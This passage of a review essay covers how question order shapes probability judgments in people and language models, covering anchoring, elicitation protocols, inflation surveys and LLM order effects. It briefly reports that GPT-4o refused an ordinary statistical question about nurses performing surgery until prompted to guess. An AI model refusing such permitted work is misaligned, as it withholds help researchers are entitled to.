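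Jazayeri and Movshon had found the same push away from a boundary in 2007, also with moving dots, but their explanation didn't involve the choice influencing the estimate. They proposed that the brain gives most weight to the nerve cells that best separate the two categories, which respond most to directions slightly to either side of the boundary. It then uses the same weighted signals for the estimate. Luu and Stocker admit that their own experiments may not rule this out. But they think the other laboratory's results count against it, because people's estimates also shifted when the researchers secretly moved the boundary just before the estimate.

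These errors are in estimates of tilt, so they don't contradict the results on confidence. Someone who ruled out "anticlockwise" would be 100% certain of "clockwise" after every choice, and Luu and Stocker don't claim that people are that certain. It seems possible to estimate a quantity as if the category were settled and still report doubt about the category.

### Evidence that arrives after the choice

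Confidence can also change after a choice because people keep gathering information. Moran (2015), in *Post choice information integration*, varied what people could see after deciding and found that they continued to gather information until they rated their confidence. An earlier choice might therefore affect their confidence by changing how they use that information.

Talluri and colleagues (2018) studied this by placing a choice between two batches of evidence. In one task, people judged a direction. In the other, they saw numbers and chose whether the average was above or below 50. After the second batch they gave an estimate, which the researchers modelled as

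$$\text{estimate} = w_1 \times \text{first batch} + w_2 \times \text{second batch} + \text{noise}.$$

*Choices change the temporal weighting of decision evidence* restates the finding that people gave the second batch more weight when it agreed with their choice. Suppose the weight is 0.6 for agreeing evidence and 0.4 for disagreeing evidence. After choosing "above 50", a person moves up 6 points for a second batch that averages 60, but down only 4 for one that averages 40. Brain recordings in *Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* suggest that people perceive disagreeing evidence normally but then use it less.

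Kvam and colleagues found that choosing first made people's later ratings less extreme, although favouring evidence that agrees with the choice would seem to make them more extreme. Both results could be true if a decision also makes people less sensitive to all later evidence, as in an earlier experiment that Luu and Stocker cite. Suppose later evidence is worth 10 points and agrees with a person's leaning on 70% of trials and disagrees on 30%. Someone who hasn't chosen gives it full weight and moves 4 points further towards that leaning on average. Someone who has chosen might give agreeing evidence a weight of 0.7 and disagreeing evidence 0.6. That person favours agreeing evidence but moves only 3.1 points on average, so the final rating is less extreme. This is a guess about how the findings fit together, and some other weights would reverse the result.

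Some findings also suggest that people do not generally favour evidence that agrees with their choice. Boldt, Sun and Desender (2025), in *How disconfirmatory evidence shapes confidence in decision-making*, reanalysed nine datasets with 176 people who judged the average colour of eight shapes. The participants' confidence depended too much on the shapes that conflicted with their choice. However, they had used these same shapes to choose, so the result may not apply to evidence that arrives after a choice.

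Another objection is that experimenters know what was on the screen but not what each person perceived. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence and its deviations from* shows that this gap can make people appear to reweight evidence after a choice when they haven't. *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* identifies a similar problem in studies where people rate two options, choose one and rate both again. The ratings can move apart even when the choice can't have caused it, because the choice also reveals a preference that the first, imprecise ratings missed. If forecasters who choose "minor" later give catastrophe a low probability, they may have already thought it unlikely before they chose.

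### When the most likely category crowds out the rest

Naming a category may also affect judgments about something else. Townsend and colleagues (2000) showed people faces from a friendly group, whose faces tended to be wide, and a hostile group, whose faces tended to be narrow. People decided whether to act defensively or in a friendly way, and on some trials they first said which group the face belonged to. They acted defensively more often when they had not categorised the face first (69% compared with 59% for narrow faces).

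People acted defensively 63% of the time after calling a narrow face hostile and 41% of the time after calling it friendly. If categorising only revealed what they already thought, the 69% would be an average of these two rates, but it is higher than both. Wang and Busemeyer found the same pattern in later experiments. As with the polls, these figures are shares of yes/no decisions, and nobody stated a probability.

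Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross studied a more specific mistake. A prediction about something in an uncertain category should draw on every category it might belong to. For a possible event *E* and two categories, *A* and *B*,

$$P(E)=P(A)\,P(E \mid A)+P(B)\,P(E \mid B).$$

Murphy and Ross found in 1994 that people who are unsure which category something belongs to generally base their predictions about it on the most likely category alone. Changing that category's features changed people's predictions, but changing those of the less likely category did not, according to *Reasoning with uncertain categories*.

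A forecaster might think the next major AI incident has a 60% chance of being a cyberattack and a 40% chance of being an industrial accident. They might also see a 5% chance that a cyberattack would cause deaths and a 50% chance that an accident would. Using both categories, the probability of deaths is 3% plus 20%, or 23%. Considering only the most likely category, cyberattack, gives 5%. If the two probabilities of deaths were swapped, the correct answer would be 32% and this shortcut would give 50%. The shortcut can therefore make a risk look much smaller or much larger than it is.

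Murphy and Ross found a habit that asking for the most likely category could encourage. But they varied the categories and not the order of the questions, so their result doesn't prove that asking this question causes the neglect. Estimating each part of the correct rule separately may help, since it brings people closer to the rule in some settings.

The words "most likely" could add to the problem. *What is a "likely" amount?*, by Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, reports six studies in which people described the most likely value of something like a cost as "likely" even when its probability was quite small. Which category is most likely also depends on how finely the scale is divided. A forecaster might give no harm 40%, minor harm 25%, serious harm 23% and catastrophic harm 12%. No harm is the most likely level, even though the probability of some harm is 60%. If the forecaster remembers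 "no harm" as the likely outcome, the next probability they give for harm could be too low.

### Explaining an outcome, and judging step by step

Derek Koehler's 1991 review, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, covers experiments in which people explained or imagined an outcome before judging how likely it was. Explaining or imagining the outcome generally raised their confidence in it. Koehler proposed that people temporarily assume the outcome is true, then interpret the evidence and look for more evidence from that point of view.

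Picking a severity level takes less work than explaining one, so the review applies most directly to questionnaires that ask for a written reason between the category and the probability. Writing the reason might affect the probability more than picking the category does, but it doesn't necessarily make people overconfident. In one experiment that Chow describes, people who wrote down reasons for and against both answers before choosing became much less overconfident.

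Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn studied a different question in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992), which was whether it matters if people judge after every piece of evidence or only at the end. In their model, evidence for a belief raises it by an amount proportional to its distance from 1, and evidence against it lowers it by an amount proportional to its distance from 0. Contrary evidence therefore lowers a strong belief more than a weak one.

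Suppose a belief starts at 50%, and each piece of news moves it 40% of the way to 100% or 0%. Good news raises it to 70%, and bad news then lowers it to 42%. In the other order, bad news lowers it to 30%, and good news then raises it to 58%. In both cases, the later news has more influence on the final belief. People who wait until the end to update their belief combine the news into a single adjustment, and with short, simple series the earliest items tend to have more influence.

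A questionnaire can make people switch between these two ways of judging. If forecasters read a report, name a category, read a second report and then give a probability, the category question makes them judge partway through. If both questions come after all the reading, the model gives no reason to expect a shift. Its predictions may not always hold. Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021) point out in *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference* that early evidence dominates in some perceptual experiments and late evidence in others, even though the tasks look equivalent.

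### How much carries over to forecasts

In the dot experiment, participants kept seeing new evidence between the choice and the rating. The three people who showed no effect also showed no clear sign of having used that evidence. This fits the model of Busemeyer and colleagues, which predicts an effect only if processing continues after the choice. In a risk survey, forecasters usually get no new information between two neighbouring questions. The effect might therefore be small for a forecaster who has already thought the matter through and larger for one who is still working it out.

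Forecasters who can look things up between questions may also search for evidence that supports their first answer. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, people who were free to choose what to look at gathered more evidence for the option they already favoured, and this affected their next choice. The bias had no such effect when they couldn't control what they saw. A survey that takes several days leaves forecasters free to search this way.

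It's also unclear what "less extreme" would mean for a rare event. With the dots, it meant closer to 50, the point of complete uncertainty, so a forecaster who gives catastrophe a 12% chance would become less extreme by raising that number. But a forecaster who names "minor" as the most likely level and then treats it as settled, like the people judging tilted lines, would lower it. Both kinds of experiment used two equally plausible categories, so neither tested a small probability at the end of a scale.

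The quiz experiments are closer to forecasting because people state probabilities about facts, and Ronis and Yates included games that had not yet happened. In 10 studies, Hu and Simmons (2023) had people predict upcoming sports results or other participants' preferences, then rate or bet on their confidence. Some participants also gave a probability for every possible outcome. Earlier research had suggested that this would reduce overconfidence, but when Hu and Simmons removed flaws in the earlier designs, they did not find the benefit they expected. Since everyone made a prediction before rating their confidence, the studies can't isolate the effect of predicting first. They still give a reason to doubt that forecasters who have named a favourite outcome will become better calibrated just by assigning probabilities to the other outcomes. A similar doubt applies to forecasters who give a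 best guess before a range.

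## Does a forecaster's first number shape the range and distribution that follow?

Forecasters often give several numbers about the same quantity, such as a best guess and a range around it. An earlier number can pull a later estimate towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In a 1974 demonstration, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. The median answer was 25% when the wheel had landed on 10 and 45% when it had landed on 65.

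Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from an initial number and don't adjust far enough away from it, even when they come up with that number themselves. Suppose someone has to give a range that they are 98% sure contains the number of foreign cars imported into the United States in 1968. They might work out a best guess of 900,000, then add and subtract 300,000. That range is much too narrow if the guess came from rough assumptions about population, car ownership and market share.

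People's ranges are usually too narrow. In *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd*, only about 30% to 35% of 90% ranges contained the true value, when 90% should have. Anchoring could explain this. If it does, asking for a best guess before the range should make the range even narrower, or at best leave it unchanged.

### Writing down a best guess

Block and Harper (1991), in *Overconfidence in Estimation*, found the opposite. Their participants, mostly psychology students, estimated unfamiliar quantities such as the area of Singapore. Some gave only a range, some wrote a best guess first, and others first saw another participant's best guess. The table shows how often the ranges contained the true value.

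| Experiment and range requested | Range only | Own best guess first | Another person's guess first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2: 50% range | 34.6% | 46.1% | not tested |
| 3: 50% range | not tested | 41.7% | 26.8% |
| 4: 50% range | 35.0% | 46.7% | 32.9% |
| 5: 90% range | 34.5% | 43.8% | not tested |
| 6: 90% range | 34.8% | 45.2% | 30.8% |

People who wrote their own best guess were still overconfident, especially about the 90% ranges, but less so than the others. In the fifth experiment, Block and Harper told another 40 people to think of a best guess and keep it in mind without writing it down. This group's ranges contained the true value 35.0% of the time, almost the same as for people who weren't asked for a best guess. Perhaps people who give only a range think of a best guess anyway, as Tversky and Kahneman supposed, and the benefit comes from writing it down.

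Block and Harper suspected that writing a guess makes people notice how little they know. In their sixth experiment, some participants rated their ability to estimate each quantity on a scale from 1 to 10 before giving a range. The average rating was 4.3 with no best guess, 3.5 after people wrote their own, and 5.1 after they saw someone else's. These ratings fit the explanation but don't prove that the lower ratings caused the better ranges.

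Anchoring did affect where people put their ranges. The middle of a person's range correlated with the other person's guess they had seen, at about 0.4 for 50% ranges and 0.5 for 90% ranges. Some movement towards that guess is reasonable, because it may contain information, unlike a number from a wheel of fortune.

Bruza, Welsh and colleagues (2011), in *Does anchoring cause overconfidence only in experts?*, repeated the comparison with 307 Australian students, who gave 80% ranges for questions about Australian football and general knowledge. Ranges were again wider when students gave a best guess first. Among students who knew little about football, the average width rose from 11% of the true value to 17.6%. Among those who knew more, it rose from 4.1% to 7.4%. Widths also rose for general knowledge, from 15.7% to 26.5% and from 10.9% to 15%.

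Bruza and colleagues suggest that ranges widen after a best guess because people favor round numbers. Someone who thinks in hundreds might give a range of 100 to 200. If they have already written 100 as their best guess, they need a lower number for the bottom of the range, so they might say 0 to 200. People who know a subject well use round numbers less often, so a best guess should widen their ranges less. The more expert students' football ranges did widen less in absolute terms, but they widened more in percentage terms, by about 80% compared with 60% for the others. Standard statistical tests showed no significant difference between experts and novices, and Bruza and colleagues found one only with a test they built for the purpose. The round-number explanation is therefore plausible but not well supported.

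They also cite a 2008 experiment by Heywood-Smith, Welsh and Begg in which a best guess led to narrower ranges, as anchoring predicts. So the effect isn't universal, but the evidence gives little reason to expect a best guess to always make a forecaster's range too narrow.

### Moving the best guess without changing the questions

Block and Harper added a question for some people and not others, as did Bruza and colleagues. To isolate the effect of order, an experiment has to ask everyone the same questions and change only the sequence. The two designs may not be equivalent, because after the first few items, a person who gives a range first knows that a best guess comes next and may start preparing one.

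In an experiment published in 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman varied only the order of the questions, asking for the best guess before, between or after the two ends of the range. The order did not affect how often the range contained the true value. Bruza and colleagues list the same paper among those in which asking for a best guess widened ranges. Both could be true if giving a best guess widens the range wherever it comes in the sequence.

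Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, ran a larger test, with 550 people in three online experiments. The answer to every question was a percentage, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Half of the participants gave a best guess, then the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, and their confidence that the range contained the truth. The other half gave the best guess last. To prevent people from looking up every answer, two-thirds of the questions were about the other survey respondents, such as how many had petted a cat in the last three days.

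The order had no significant effect on the width of the ranges. With the best guess first, the average widths were 42.0, 43.6 and 38.6 percentage points in the three experiments. With the best guess last, they were 42.7, 41.4 and 41.9. People's confidence in their ranges was nearly the same in both orders, at 73% to 76%. When Mandel and colleagues converted every range to an 80% range, the ranges contained the truth 60% to 68% of the time, with no significant difference between the orders.

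The best guesses may also have been slightly more accurate when they came last. In the three experiments, their average error was 22.1, 21.6 and 21.5 points when they came first, and 20.5, 19.7 and 20.1 points when they came last. Mandel and colleagues call this weak evidence, because eight of their nine tests found no significant effect. But a small benefit seems more likely than none, because the difference went the same way in all three experiments and was 0.29 standard deviations when they pooled the data (confidence interval 0.12 to 0.45).

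Mandel and colleagues excluded answers in which the best guess fell outside the person's own range. About a quarter of the sets of answers were incomplete or incoherent in the first two experiments, and about a tenth in the third. Excluding incoherent answers makes the ranges easier to analyse, but it could hide an order effect that pushes the best guess outside the range. An experiment on inflation forecasts looked for this kind of disagreement between best guess and range.

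### Inflation forecasts in two orders

Economic surveys often ask for both a point forecast, which is a single number, and a density forecast, which divides 100% among several ranges of outcomes. *Order Matters* (Phillot and Rosenblatt-Wisch, 2024) tested the effect of question order in Deloitte's Swiss survey of chief financial officers. Respondents gave the inflation rate they expected in two years' time and assigned probabilities to eight ranges, from below −4% to above 4%. Between late 2014 and late 2017, a computer randomly chose which question each person saw first. The analysis included 637 responses with the point forecast first and 631 with the density forecast first.

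They compared the two answers using a method from Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), who had found that professional forecasters' point forecasts and distributions don't always match. A person who gives a 40% chance to inflation between 0% and 1% doesn't say where in that range the 40% belongs, so the method calculates the lowest and highest averages that the distribution allows.

Phillot and Rosenblatt-Wisch illustrate this with a forecaster who gives 30% to inflation between −1% and 0%, 40% to 0–1%, 20% to 1–2%, and 10% to 2–4%. Putting all the probability at the bottom of each range gives

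$$0.3(-1)+0.4(0)+0.2(1)+0.1(2)=0.1,$$

and putting it at the top gives

$$0.3(0)+0.4(1)+0.2(2)+0.1(4)=1.2.$$

A point forecast between 0.1% and 1.2% is consistent with this distribution, and a point forecast of 1.5% is too high. The test is lenient because any average the distribution could have passes. Using the middle of each range gives a single average of 0.65%, which lets us measure the size of a disagreement but requires assuming where the probability lies within each range.

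| | Point forecast first | Distribution first |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast consistent with distribution | 81.6% | 75.3% |
| Point forecast too low | 9.4% | 4.0% |
| Point forecast too high | 8.9% | 20.8% |
| Mean point forecast | 0.76% | 0.92% |
| Mean of the distributions | 0.68% | 0.66% |

Asking for the distribution first raised the share of inconsistent forecasts from about 18% to 25%. Nearly all of the change came from the point forecasts, which were 0.16 percentage points higher on average when they came second. The distributions hardly changed. The average probability of inflation between 0% and 1% was 47.5% in one order and 47.3% in the other, and no range's average probability differed by more than 1.5 points.

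The average probabilities of extreme outcomes were also similar, at 0.62% and 0.71% for inflation above 4%. Individual answers for that range varied more when the distribution came first, but answers for inflation between −4% and −2% varied more when it came second. There is no clear pattern, and these ranges received so little probability that a few unusual answers could change the results considerably.

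Some of the inconsistency may arise because forecasters mean different things by a point forecast. In a survey by the European Central Bank, about 75% of forecasters said they report the average of their distribution, 20% the median and 7% the most likely value. In the example above, the median lies between 0% and 1%, so a point forecast of 1.1% would match the average but not the median. When Phillot and Rosenblatt-Wisch checked point forecasts against the median instead, consistency was 74.4% with the point forecast first and 71.0% with it second, a difference that could be due to chance. Point forecasts given after the distribution still tended to be too high.

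Anchoring doesn't explain the result well. The eight ranges were symmetrical around zero, so anchoring on the middle of the scale would have moved people's point forecasts towards zero, but the forecasts moved away from it. The point forecasts were also spread out about as much in both orders. People who have just given a whole distribution might assume that the next question is about something different, such as the inflation rate their company plans for, but the experiment didn't test this.

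The order effect is fairly convincing because respondents' exchange-rate forecasts, which the order of the inflation questions shouldn't affect, were similar in both groups. However, many officers took the anonymous survey more than once, so the 1,268 responses came from fewer people. Returning respondents knew both questions were coming, and anyone could go back and edit an answer. Phillot and Rosenblatt-Wisch argue that this would reduce inconsistency, so the effect on people seeing the questions for the first time could be larger.

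They recommend asking for the point forecast first, partly because it makes the answers more consistent and the point forecasts more accurate. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because although both point forecasts and distributions were somewhat more accurate when they came first, most of the differences between orders were not significant. The distributions were more accurate than the point forecasts. On average, the lower each of the four sets of forecasts was, the more accurate it was. If inflation was lower than most people expected, whichever order produced lower forecasts would look more accurate.

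In both this experiment and that of Mandel and colleagues, order affected the single best number more clearly than it affected the range or distribution. But people gave slightly better best guesses after a range, while the financial officers gave slightly worse point forecasts after a distribution. The order that is more accurate for one format may therefore not be more accurate for another.

### Why expert protocols start with the limits

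Organisations that rely on expert judgment often use a protocol with a fixed sequence of questions. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), experts make their own estimates, discuss them, and revise them before an analyst combines the results. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA to estimate risks such as AI-assisted cyberattacks.

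For each quantity, IDEA uses a four-step question:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values?

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, another widely used protocol, also asks for the range before the median. Giving the limits first should make experts consider evidence for extreme values before they settle on a best guess, and stop them from anchoring the limits on that guess. Mandel and colleagues say they were the first to test whether this order makes best guesses more accurate. Best guesses were slightly better when people gave the limits first, which offers some support for the first part of the reasoning. Ranges were no wider in that order, so the results don't support the claim about anchoring.

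The main evidence for the four-step question concerns its last step. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) compared the four-step question with a three-point question that fixes the confidence level in advance, for example by asking for an 80% range. In three studies, a total of 79 experts predicted rates of infectious diseases or populations of marine invertebrates. Overall, 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, which is much better than people usually do. In two of the studies, the four-step question appeared to reduce overconfidence more than the three-point question did, by 0.61 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the benefit could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

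This comparison supports letting experts choose their own confidence level, but it doesn't test whether the limits should come first, because both formats asked for them first. Letting experts choose makes sense if people find it hard to produce a range for a level someone else chose. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which software developers estimated how long tasks would take. The developers' ranges were equally wide whether they were asked for 90%, 75% or 50% confidence. Block and Harper's results look similar, since people's 90% ranges contained the truth about as often as other people's 50% ranges.

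Because experts choose different confidence levels, an analyst has to convert their ranges to a common one. The method that Mandel and colleagues took from IDEA stretches or shrinks each side of the range around the best guess. If *B* is the best guess, *L* and *U* are the lower and upper limits, *C* is the expert's confidence and *S* is the target confidence, the new limits are

$$B-(B-L)\frac{S}{C}\quad\text{and}\quad B+(U-B)\frac{S}{C}.$$

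Suppose a forecaster says that the probability of catastrophic harm from AI is between 4% and 30%, with a best guess of 12% and 75% confidence in the range. Converting this to a 90% range multiplies the distance from the best guess to each limit by 1.2, giving 2.4% to 33.6%. If the forecaster were only 50% confident, the same conversion would give a lower limit of −2.4%, which the analyst would have to cut off at zero.

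Under the formula, an order effect on the best guess can also change the final range, even if the forecaster gives the same limits. If the best guess fell from 12% to 8%, with confidence at 75%, the 90% range would become 3.2% to 34.4%. Both ends of that range would be slightly higher than before, an artefact of the formula that the forecaster presumably didn't intend.

The four-step question also differs from a simple range request in its format. Teigen and Jørgensen got wider ranges when they asked different people for the lower and upper limits than when each person gave both limits together. Soll and Klayman found less overconfidence when they replaced a request for an 80% range with two separate questions, one for a value the truth had a 90% chance of exceeding and one for a value it had a 90% chance of falling below. If a team switched from asking for a simple 80% range to the four-step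 question and saw better results, the separate limits, the best guess or the choice of confidence level could be responsible, so the team couldn't attribute the improvement to the order.

Asking several questions about each quantity also takes time that a team could use in other ways. Mandel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people gave four logically related probabilities and the researchers adjusted them to obey the rules of probability. The adjustment improved accuracy by 0.96 standard deviations, more than three times the benefit Mandel and colleagues found from asking for the best guess last. The two studies used different tasks, so the comparison is rough.

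### A probability for every interval

A forecaster can also skip the range and give a probability for every interval on a scale. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 people to predict the high temperature in Pittsburgh a month later. Each person gave a 90% range, answered separate questions about the lower and upper limits, and assigned probabilities to nine temperature intervals. The probabilities had to add up to 100%.

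The researchers turned the nine probabilities into a 90% range by starting with the most likely interval and adding its neighbours. For example, a forecaster might give 8% to the 40s (in degrees Fahrenheit), 45% to the 50s, 30% to the 60s, 12% to the 70s and 5% to the 80s. The 50s, 60s and 70s add up to 87%. The remaining 3% is three-eighths of the 8% in the 40s, so the range extends about 4 degrees into them. The 90% range is therefore roughly 46 to 80 degrees.

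Ranges built from interval probabilities contained the actual temperature 88% of the time, close to the ideal 90%. Ordinary ranges and ranges with separately elicited limits each contained it 74% of the time. In a second experiment, 116 people predicted the temperature in Washington, each using only one format. Ranges built from interval probabilities contained the actual temperature 74% of the time, compared with 29% for ordinary ranges.

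These differences between formats may include an order effect. In a third experiment, people who had first assigned probabilities to every interval considered a wider set of values when they later gave ordinary ranges. This could have affected the Pittsburgh experiment, in which everyone used all three formats in a random order that the researchers didn't record. If assigning interval probabilities first improved some people's ordinary ranges, the 74% would make the ordinary format look better than it is. That could be one reason ordinary ranges did so much worse in the second experiment, although the participants and the city were also different.

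Giving a probability for every interval makes people consider outcomes that they might otherwise ignore, including extreme ones, but it also makes their answers depend on the intervals. In the Washington experiment, the width of the ranges varied with how the researchers divided the scale, although the share of ranges that contained the true value didn't vary significantly. *Measuring inflation expectations* reports large experiments in the United States and Germany in which shifting, compressing or expanding the intervals did the same to people's forecasts. The Swiss financial officers' distributions barely changed with question order, but they might have looked quite different if Deloitte had offered different intervals.

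## Do language models give different probabilities when the questions are reordered?

At least two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, give different probabilities when the questions are reordered. In the most direct test, Vitali and Banaji varied the order of the questions and had both models write out their probabilities.

Their main task concerns two hospital colleagues, a man and a woman. The prompt states that one is a doctor and the other a nurse, but not which is which. The model first estimates the probability that the man is the doctor, before any evidence (the prior). It is then told that the man (or, in half of the sessions, the woman) recently performed surgery, and estimates the probabilities again (the posterior). The model also estimates what percentage of doctors of that person's sex perform surgery, and what percentage of nurses do. These are the likelihoods, which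 describe how probable the evidence would be if the person were a doctor or a nurse.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior that fits the other answers. If *p* is the prior probability that the person who operated is the doctor, *D* is the share of doctors who perform surgery and *N* is the share of nurses who do, then

$$\text{posterior}=\frac{pD}{pD+(1-p)N}.$$

People did the same task in a 2019 experiment. When the man had operated, their median answers were 70% for the prior, 70% for doctors and 9% for nurses. Those figures give a posterior of 95%, the same as the median posterior people stated.

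The rule doesn't depend on when someone states the likelihoods. Vitali and Banaji put the likelihood questions first in half of the sessions and last in the other half. Each model completed 420 sessions, and the researchers compared the models with 294 people from the 2019 experiment. A second task, with 840 sessions per model and 348 people, was about a pilot and a flight attendant, one of whom had talked to air traffic control. The table gives the median answers when the likelihood questions came first and when they came last.

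| Task | Respondent | Prior (first / last) | Posterior (first / last) | Order effect on posterior (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71% / 50% | 100% / 95% | 0.74 |
| Doctor | GPT-4o | 70% / 73% | 95% / 99% | 0.54 |
| Doctor | People | 75% / 70% | 84% / 99% | 0.33 |
| Pilot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 93% / 95% | 100% / 95% | 0.89 |
| Pilot | GPT-4o | 95% / 80% | 100% / 95% | 0.99 |
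| Pilot | People | 80% / 80% | 90% / 90% | 0.01 |

### Consistent shifts, but not always large ones

The *r* values in the last column don't measure how far the answers moved, although they make the models look far more sensitive to order than people. If every session in one order is paired with every session in the other, *r* is the share of pairs in which one order gives the higher posterior, minus the share in which it gives the lower one. In the doctor task, all 210 of Claude's posteriors were 100% when the likelihoods came first, and 55 of 210 were 100% when they came last. The likelihoods-first posterior is therefore higher in 74% of pairs, equal in 26% and never lower, so *r* is 0.74.

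People's answers shifted by more percentage points than the models' did in this task. Their mean posterior was 77% when the likelihoods came first and 87% when they came last. GPT-4o's means were 94% and 97%, and Claude's were 100% and about 97%. The models' answers varied so little between sessions that a 3-point shift was enough to tell the two orders apart.

A small shift near 100% can still matter to anyone estimating a rare risk. Claude's median probability that the nurse had operated was 5% when the likelihoods came last, but its answer was zero in every session when they came first.

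Some priors moved much further. Asking for likelihoods first raised Claude's median prior from 50% to 71% in the doctor task, and GPT-4o's from 80% to 95% in the pilot task, although neither model had yet been given any information about the two people. Perhaps the questions about surgery shifted Claude's answer towards surgeons, who are more likely to be men than doctors in general are. That would change the question's meaning, as in the abortion surveys. Or perhaps Claude tends to avoid guessing a job from someone's sex, but does so less after a request for statistics. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

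### Which order was more coherent?

In all 420 doctor sessions, Claude answered that 0% of nurses perform surgery, and GPT-4o gave the same answer in 99.3% of them. If this percentage (*N*) is zero, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 100% for any prior above zero. Claude was therefore perfectly coherent when it stated the likelihoods first, but it gave a posterior below 100% in 155 of 210 sessions when it stated them last.

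Rounding explains some of those 155 answers. At Claude's median figures, the prior is 50% and 21% of doctors perform surgery. A posterior of 99% then requires about 0.2% of nurses to perform surgery, which rounds to zero, but a posterior of 95% requires 1.1%, which rounds to 1%.

GPT-4o became less coherent in the same task when asked for the likelihoods first. Its median posterior was 99% with the likelihoods last and 95% with them first, even though it had just answered that no nurses perform surgery. In the pilot task, which had nearly the same structure, asking for the likelihoods first instead raised its posterior from 95% to 100%.

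One possible reason is a difference in wording. GPT-4o refused to answer the likelihood question when it came first in the doctor task, so the researchers added a sentence telling it not to worry about sources and to give its best guess. That sentence might have made its later answers more cautious. Claude didn't need the added sentence, so its results are easier to interpret.

Shifts this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance. After the pilot task, the models answered questions about a different scenario, which came in two wordings. The later wording couldn't affect the posteriors the models had already given, and those posteriors differed negligibly between the two groups (*r* was 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for Claude).

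It is less clear how far the results generalise. Both tasks involve stereotypes about men and women, and models may have learned to be unusually careful about that subject. The prompts also required only numbers in a fixed format, which left the models little room to reason in writing. The versions tested date from August 2024 and February 2025, so both models were old by late 2026.

### A reasoning model that hardly moved

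*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* covers 121 two-player games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe, and each model evaluated every game 20 times. Reversing the order of two probability questions for o3 hardly changed the payoffs, which suggests that a model that reasons before answering may be less sensitive to order.

But a payoff combines two probabilities, and it can stay the same when both of them change. Let *w* be the probability that the first player wins if there is no draw, and *d* the probability of a draw. If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, the first player's expected payoff is

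$$(1-d)(2w-1).$$

The payoff is 0.04 both when *w* is 60% and *d* is 80% and when *w* is 70% and *d* is 90%. Shifts in *w* and *d* are unlikely to cancel like this across many games, but in games that usually end in a draw, the payoff is close to zero almost regardless of *w*.

For a game that requires seven in a row on a 10-by-10 board, another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, gave a 95% probability of a draw and a 5% probability that the first player wins if there is no draw. These probabilities imply that the second player would win 19 out of 20 games that had a winner. The model had apparently given the first player's overall chance of winning instead. The expected payoff hides this error because it is still −0.045, close to the zero of a balanced game.

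Averages can hide changed answers in other tests too. In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), GPT-4o answered 39 of 50 questions correctly before the researchers relabelled the answer options and 39 afterwards, but 11 of its answers changed. Four changed when the researchers repeated the original prompt.

Another possible reason for o3's stability is that it decides both answers before writing the first. In one of the published reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 considered the draw question first, although it was listed second. It then went back and forth between the two questions and settled on 60% and 80% before writing either answer. If o3 does something similar, its answers may be less stable when the questions are asked in successive turns, because it would have to give its first answer before seeing the second question.

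### Reordering questions about support for housing

*Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) randomised question order for eight open-weight models, but measured preferences rather than probabilities. The models played American renters and homeowners of different political affiliations. In two questions, they rated their support for affordable housing an eighth of a mile from home and two miles away, on a scale from 1 to 4.

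Among 843 real respondents, moving the project closer reduced support by 0.285 points more for owners than for renters. Qwen 2.5 14B came closest to this, with a difference of 0.242 points. That figure is an average of two question orders, and it is closer to the human figure than the result from either order. The difference was about 0.06 points when the model rated the nearby project first, and 0.367 points larger, about 0.43, when it rated the distant project first.

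The problem is clearer in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. Moving the project closer raised the model's support by nearly half a point in one order and lowered it by about 0.4 points in the other, a difference of about 0.90 points. The average change was a rise of only 0.03 points, so a researcher who saw only the average would think that distance didn't matter to the model.

Question order had no clear effect on the owner–renter difference among people. The estimated shift was 0.036 points, with a confidence interval from −0.169 to 0.235, so a moderate effect is still possible. Cai and colleagues didn't directly test whether the models were more sensitive to order than people were.

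They also tested whether explaining a choice before or after making it affects the choice, by comparing three models' choices with those from matched runs without an explanation. Gemma 3 12B made the same choice 99% of the time when the explanation came afterwards, but only 65% of the time when it came first. For Phi-4 the figures were 79% and 70%, so ordinary variation between runs may account for much of its apparent change. These results add to the concern that writing a reason between giving a category and giving a probability could by itself change the answer.

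The experiment shows that question order can change a model's answers in a task where order made no clear difference to people. Like the opinion polls, it doesn't show how far reordering would move a probability.

### Answering along the way or only at the end

The timing of a question can also change a model's judgment. *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, by Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, examines whether it matters if a model states its belief after each item of evidence or only at the end. Hogarth and Einhorn's work on belief updating showed that this timing can affect whether people give more weight to early or late evidence. Models and people showed opposite biases in how they weighted early and late evidence.

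This result is about evidence order, but it is relevant to questionnaires that ask for a category partway through a set of documents. A research team that knows how an early question affects human forecasters can't assume it will affect a model the same way. In the doctor task, for example, asking for likelihoods first lowered the posteriors of people and GPT-4o but raised Claude's.

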